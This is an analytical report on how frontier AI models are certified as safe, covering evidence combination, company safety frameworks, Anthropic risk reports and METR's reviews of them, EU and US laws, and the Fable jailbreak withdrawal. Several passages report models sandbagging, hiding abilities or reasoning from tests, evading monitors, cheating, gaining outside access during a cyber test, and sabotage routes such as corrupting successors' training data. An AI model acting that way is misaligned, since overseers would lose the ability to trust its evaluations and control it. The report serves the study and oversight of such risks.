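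METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by nearly 80% in three months, which is how long the review of the Gemini case took. An inability argument may therefore be out of date by the time anyone has checked it. Once a model can do the dangerous task, its developer has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse the ability. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

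### Combining different kinds of evidence

Safety engineers in other industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how a company designs and builds its products. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise lists several kinds of evidence for AI, including tests of behaviour, comparisons with other systems, and "mechanistic" evidence that explains how a model produces its behaviour.

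*Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes how METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. METR tested what the model could do, used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. The search suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, but it also found many cases of cheating.

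Two modest pieces of evidence could add a great deal to the failed test in the earlier example. Suppose that researchers examine the model's internal workings and find no trace of the ability. They would get this result for 90% of models that lack it and 10% of models that have it, a ratio of 9. Suppose also that a search of the model's written reasoning finds nothing suspicious, with the same ratio. The starting odds of 9 to 1 then become

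9 × (0.95/0.60) × 9 × 9, or about 1,154 to 1,

which is a confidence of just over 99.9%.

This multiplication is valid only if the results of the test and the two further checks are unrelated, both among models that have the ability and among models that lack it. That could easily be false, because a model that fails the test on purpose is probably also careful about what it writes in its reasoning. If every capable model that failed the test did so deliberately, and a search of their reasoning would find nothing in any of them, a clean search would no longer be evidence that a model lacks the ability. Examining the model's internal workings would still raise confidence to about 99%, provided that the model could not hide the ability there too.

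A developer can also argue both that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it has one. After the single failed test, there is a 6.6% chance that the model has the ability. If safeguards would fail to stop 1% of models with the ability from causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 0.07%, which would meet the 99.9% threshold. But a model that can hide its ability from tests may also be able to defeat safeguards. If safeguards would fail against half of the capable models that get through the test, the risk is 3.3%. The findings on GPT-6.2 Astra are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the model showed more awareness of tests and, in some tests, more skill at evading monitors.

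Different pieces of evidence can also share errors because the same people supplied them. If a developer runs the tests, provides the records of the model's reasoning and answers questions about both, one mistake or omission by its staff could affect everything the certifier sees. An outside evaluator can reduce this dependence by running its own tests and inspecting the original records, but only if the developer gives it enough access and time.

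## 2025 and 2026: companies judge their own models, and laws require them to explain

Outsiders can test an AI model and criticise a company's reasoning, but the company usually decides whether the model is safe enough. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or internal committees make that decision under safety frameworks the companies wrote. Laws in the European Union and three American states now require developers to explain how they manage the largest risks. European officials can also order a company to withdraw a model, and since June 2026 the US government has intervened in some releases.

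### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if comparisons with other companies' models play a major role in the decision to proceed.

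The policy calls for Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The decision threshold comes from the same comparison, but the policy sets no probability, and Anthropic estimates both the benefits and the risks itself.

At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. When OpenAI updated its rules in April 2025, it explained that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, reviews both reports and advises senior management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Management can accept or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with certain dangerous abilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but does not define "sufficiently" numerically.

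In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

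Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model with tracked dangerous abilities. For the more serious abilities, staff must also write a safety case. The framework does not identify the governance function, but Google (2026) elsewhere names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's one-paragraph section on governance thin.

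| Company | Who prepares the assessment | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Senior management | Board | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
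| Google DeepMind | Not stated | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | Remaining risk is "acceptable" |

All three companies act as both applicant and certifier. Boeing's employees also judged their own company's aircraft, but on behalf of a government agency that could take the work back. No agency delegated the approval of AI models to these companies, so an agency would need new authority to take it over.

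### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. By December 2025, nine of the twelve companies with published frameworks had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

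The first version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund trace this history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* to show that the commitment was always weaker than many readers had assumed.

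In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It argued that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model.

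Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that could largely automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

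Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers. The company has a financial interest in believing this, and outsiders can't easily test it. Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, nevertheless accept that the underlying problem is real. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its models added. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the promise openly, but worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

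OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the industry norm. Google considers competitors' models when it assesses misuse risk, reasoning that a new model adds little risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already available.

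This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can allow a lot of risk to build up. Suppose that companies release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from all existing models. After ten such releases, the total risk is

1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times what it was at the start,

although every company followed the rule.

### Moving the thresholds

Companies can also loosen or tighten a framework by changing what it measures. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying the standard for the first time. It called the revision minor, arguing that the threats the standard addressed did not depend much on theft by employees.

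A change in July 2026 concerned the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is plausibly the main reason. Dramatic acceleration means double the previous rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress comes from a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, or ninefold in all. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

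9 × 9 = 81-fold.

The July revision addressed the case where progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and would have dropped to threefold, but AI's help kept it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because threefold annual progress would take two years to reach ninefold. But Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because total progress is no faster than before. It reasoned that a steady trend is likely to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. That purpose is defensible, but the revision also affects oversight, because crossing this threshold makes outside review of a heavily redacted risk report compulsory.

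Companies have also tightened their frameworks in other ways. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request an outside review at any time and to approve the reviewer. The same month, Google added a lower tier of dangerous abilities to begin assessing some risks before they became severe. Google had already started reviewing risky uses of models inside the company, but for misuse by outsiders it still requires a finding of acceptable risk only before external release.

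A company may also pause without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Together with OpenAI's pause in August, this is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it judges itself ready.

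### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scores twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion.

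| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where closing it requires the least new science. Any of the companies could appoint a senior risk officer or have internal auditors check its safety work. Only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in detail, and eight of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Companies often did not make clear who made the final decision or who had a veto.

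Even the best risk analysis scored low, which is more worrying because copying it would not help other companies much. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero for looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed.

The researchers scored what each company's document promised, which may differ from what the company does, so these percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. They looked more at whether a commitment was present than at its quality. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so a company with a different but reasonable approach could lose marks. The peer ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because it takes the best of twelve subjective scores on each criterion, and the best score is the most likely to include an error in the company's favour. The study predates the 2026 versions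 of the Anthropic and Google frameworks.

### A risk report and its outside review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the company's first risk report on its own models. It covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in May and August 2025, and assesses the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

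They considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of its successors, or distorting decisions in a major government. Three general claims supported their conclusion: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

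Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They were only describing how much risk they thought there was. Such a report is useful, but it lets a company avoid saying how much risk would be too much.

METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day. METR's reviewers saw an unredacted report, a critical review by another team at Anthropic, samples of test data, and the evidence the company had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an important threshold. They sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on, then followed up in writing and in interviews. For example, they asked how the company had checked its monitoring systems and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower.

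METR sorted its objections by severity. A critical issue would probably change the report's main conclusion, a significant one would add real uncertainty without changing it, and a minor one was very unlikely to matter. METR found no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and seventeen minor issues, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising the report.

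They disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad intentions would probably reveal them in its written reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim "instinctually", without writing it down, and that the company's tests might not detect this. On a minor issue, Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 as evidence that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR replied that being easy to trick gives almost no information about ability. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then give it less important work. METR suggested that a model might do so anyway, to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

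METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. The second reason weakens as models become more capable. If METR was right about hidden reasoning, a later report would need better evidence about the model's intentions to reach the same conclusion.

Customers had been using Opus 4 for five months when the review came out, so the reviewers could not have stopped its release. They did influence the report. At METR's suggestion, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared private estimates of how much more computing had gone into training the new model. METR also confirmed that the passages missing from the public version were small, clearly marked and reasonable to withhold.

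### The reports of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its next model, Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating research. Crossing it would have required the company to show that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed it, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The company still published a sabotage report, and METR reviewed two versions of it.

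Two weeks later the new policy removed both the threshold and Anthropic's duty to show that the risk is acceptable. It replaced that duty with regular risk reports, which cover more models, including some that Anthropic uses only internally.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models might be better at acting secretly than it believed, and might recognise tests more often.

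METR reviewed two parts of this report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the part on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

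A company's power to veto reviews makes the published ones less informative even if it never uses that power, because readers may not know whether any reviews were blocked. If 30 of every 100 reviews were critical and companies blocked half of those, readers would see 15 critical reviews out of 85, or about 18% instead of 30%.

For the part on automated research, METR had far more access, including to extensive private data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded. This kind of judgement can determine whether the company needs an outside review.

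METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it might help competitors. The reviewers were free to disclose the redactions and to publish their overall conclusions about risk. With more access, METR could form a better-informed opinion, but readers could not check much of its reasoning and had to take more on trust.

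Timing also limits these reviews. METR's second review appeared 113 days after the date the risk report covered, long enough for AI time horizons to have roughly doubled. Reviewers can work before a model's release, as METR did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. It called its assessment preliminary. Anthropic did not pay for this work but could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

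Anthropic's policy now requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and rules out teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their success. These rules address payment better than access. An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to see the next model, and may be reluctant to risk losing it. METR's record is reassuring, since it has published disagreements with Anthropic and continued to receive access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed four companies at once, which makes METR less dependent on any one of them.

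### Europe asks for acceptable risk

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. Most leading developers meet this requirement by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must show in another way that it complies.

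Under the code, a company writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. According to METR's comparison of safety policies, the company must define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model.

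The code also asks for independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already completed the full process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it may also give companies less reason to help create more of them.

By the time it releases a model, the company must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The model can go on sale without the Office approving the report. Since 2 August 2026, officials have been able to demand information, test a model themselves or through independent experts, and require the company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

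Under European law, a company must therefore justify its own finding that the risk is acceptable. Unlike a drug maker, it does not have to persuade the regulator first. The company also proposes the criteria for acceptable risk, so an official who disagrees with its finding may have to challenge both the criteria and the evidence.

### American states ask for an explanation

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new law omits the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious safety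 incidents.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes, and its maximum European fine would be about $1.5 billion. The SaferAI researchers add that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. A promise to "consider" a pause is very hard to break, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

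Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their more ambitious ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it presents as explaining how its practices match Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). A company that abandons a promise made only in its voluntary policy may be embarrassed but not fined.

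New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed this ban and aligned most of the text with SB 53. Once the Act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has followed the same approach with SB 315.

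| Law | What the company must do | To whom | If officials say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Justify its finding that the risk is acceptable | AI Office | Release goes ahead; officials can later restrict or withdraw the model |
| California, SB 53 | Explain how it manages risk, and follow its own framework | The public and state officials | Release goes ahead |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Explain, on the Californian model | The public and state officials | Release goes ahead |

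### Trust but verify

The best argument for California's approach is that legislators do not yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to address this by making companies produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies understand the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions. Officials then check whether the companies' claims are true.

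This resembles the case for waiting when a study can settle the question, and it has the same weakness. Disclosure is valuable if it leads to better decisions before a disaster, and less so if officials cannot check the claims or lack the power to act on them. The Carnegie writers accept that further measures should follow SB 53. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

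Several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Another writer joined the California agency that receives companies' safety reports. The report discloses these moves. They do not show that its argument is biased, but they illustrate how few people know the subject well, which will make independent verification harder to staff.

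Critics of disclosure can point to Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, but it may still proceed if competitors are doing the same. Williams and Freund doubt that a company would alarm people as much by admitting unacceptable risk and defending the release as by actually pausing. SB 53 would not prohibit the release, because the company would have met the law's only requirements by following its framework and telling the truth.

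Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It writes in the policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern every leading developer and decide which safety arguments are adequate. This would be difficult in practice because the third parties would need the kind of access METR had in October 2026, enough staff to use it, and a way to reach a decision before the next model made their findings out of date.

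## June to November 2026: the US government decides which models may be released

In June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw an AI model from sale and persuaded another to limit a launch. Congress had passed no law on who may release a frontier model. Officials relied on export controls and on an executive order that disclaims any power to require permission, and they did not publish the standard they applied.

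### The June order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and some officials wanted to review such models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May President Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

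The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

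The threshold only determines which models the government will examine. A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not affect whether it is covered. The order does not define how much risk is acceptable or specify what officials may do if they find too much.

The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models, and that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model therefore has no appeal under the order, although it can formally decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role. The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and also decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake.

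### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

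On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the jailbreak grave and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both versions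 and calls the facts murky.

Anthropic reported on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same demonstration.

Sacks and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Sacks was concerned with whether someone could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic with whether doing so gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak did almost no harm, if harm is measured by what a model adds to the tools people already have. A narrow jailbreak can be a warning that someone will find a broader one, but testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable before its launch without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. However, Anthropic ran the comparison with other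 models itself, and the government has not published its own evidence.

Anthropic also objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is currently impossible. If Commerce was demanding perfect resistance, Anthropic is right, for the same reason that a court requiring certainty would convict nobody. But the letter stated no standard, so Anthropic had to guess what Commerce required.

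### An uncertain legal basis

Export control law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), written after Bloomberg had published the letter, is more sceptical.

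Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreign nationals. It also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable users receive answers but never see the numerical weights that make up the model. Regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but under the regulations, potential access to a technology is not a release.

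Anthropic complied with the order instead of suing. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged it in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, but a company can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Few companies would wait for a court to rule while their best product was off the market. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

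### How Fable came back

On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that other agencies had concluded Fable could safely return too, but that the NSA and the Pentagon still had to agree. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since designating it a "supply-chain risk", after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export controls. Because Anthropic needed the consent of a department that was openly hostile to it, regulatory capture was not the danger here.

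The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic promised to report malicious use of its models to officials, look for and address security risks, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

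The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Anthropic also relies on other safeguards, including monitoring for misuse, and said the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker.

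The Commerce Department had treated the old safeguards as inadequate. But Anthropic reported that the department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks on how much each adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. The scale would give officials a clearer basis for a recall, but the companies writing it have models to sell.

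### A launch limited to 20 companies

On 25 June Axios reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

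About 20 companies received the model the next day. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company believed that GPT-5.6 was better at helping people find and fix software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI accepted the limits as the fastest route to a general release, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems and others.

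OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after CAISI had carried out further tests and the company had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that, according to a source, the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", though Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable a week earlier.

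A short delay of this kind can be worthwhile. If a model is useful for six months before a better one replaces it, 13 days of restricted access lose at most 7% of its benefits. If an undetected flaw would do ten times as much harm as the model does good, the delay does more good than harm when the tests have more than a 0.7% chance of finding and fixing such a flaw. This justifies testing before release, but it does not explain why officials also needed to approve each early customer.

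### A framework nobody may copy

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline but would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials showed the framework to a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not let them scan or photograph it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI developers complained about the secrecy.

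Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August describes the framework's contents, citing sources. The framework covers closed-source models, whose weights are private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30-day review, developers must limit their own employees' access, store the model securely and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, instead of a single office that could be held responsible.

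One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026). In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

Leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download, is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so the case for waiting until tests are complete is strongest for open models. Officials may have thought that American open models were not yet dangerous enough to matter, or that restricting them would help Chinese developers, but without a published framework the public cannot know their reasons.

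Keeping some of the tests secret is easier to defend, because publishing the exact tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can contest it. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026) quotes him in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* and asks how the administration would enforce a voluntary process.

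### Is it licensing?

The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests how the government can enforce its requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. It argues that the government's steps together created a licence, though no single step did, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request.

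The administration replies that the order expressly rules out licensing, and that tests and meetings are voluntary. Another article in Just Security partly supports this, arguing that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly have stopped him. Legally, a company that has not received an export control letter may release whatever it likes.

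The critics have the better argument that the framework is not voluntary in practice, though it rests on only two companies. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, and made clear that it did so reluctantly. Neither case shows whether the government would act against a company that released a covered model without offering it for review. If it did not, the framework would be voluntary.

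| Step | Who decided | Evidence | Published standard | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models, from 2 June | Director of the NSA | Classified test of hacking ability | None | None under the order |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, 12 June | Commerce Department | Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak | None | Limited challenge in court |
| Return of Fable, 30 June | Commerce Department, after consulting security agencies | Tests of the revised safeguards | None | Limited challenge in court |
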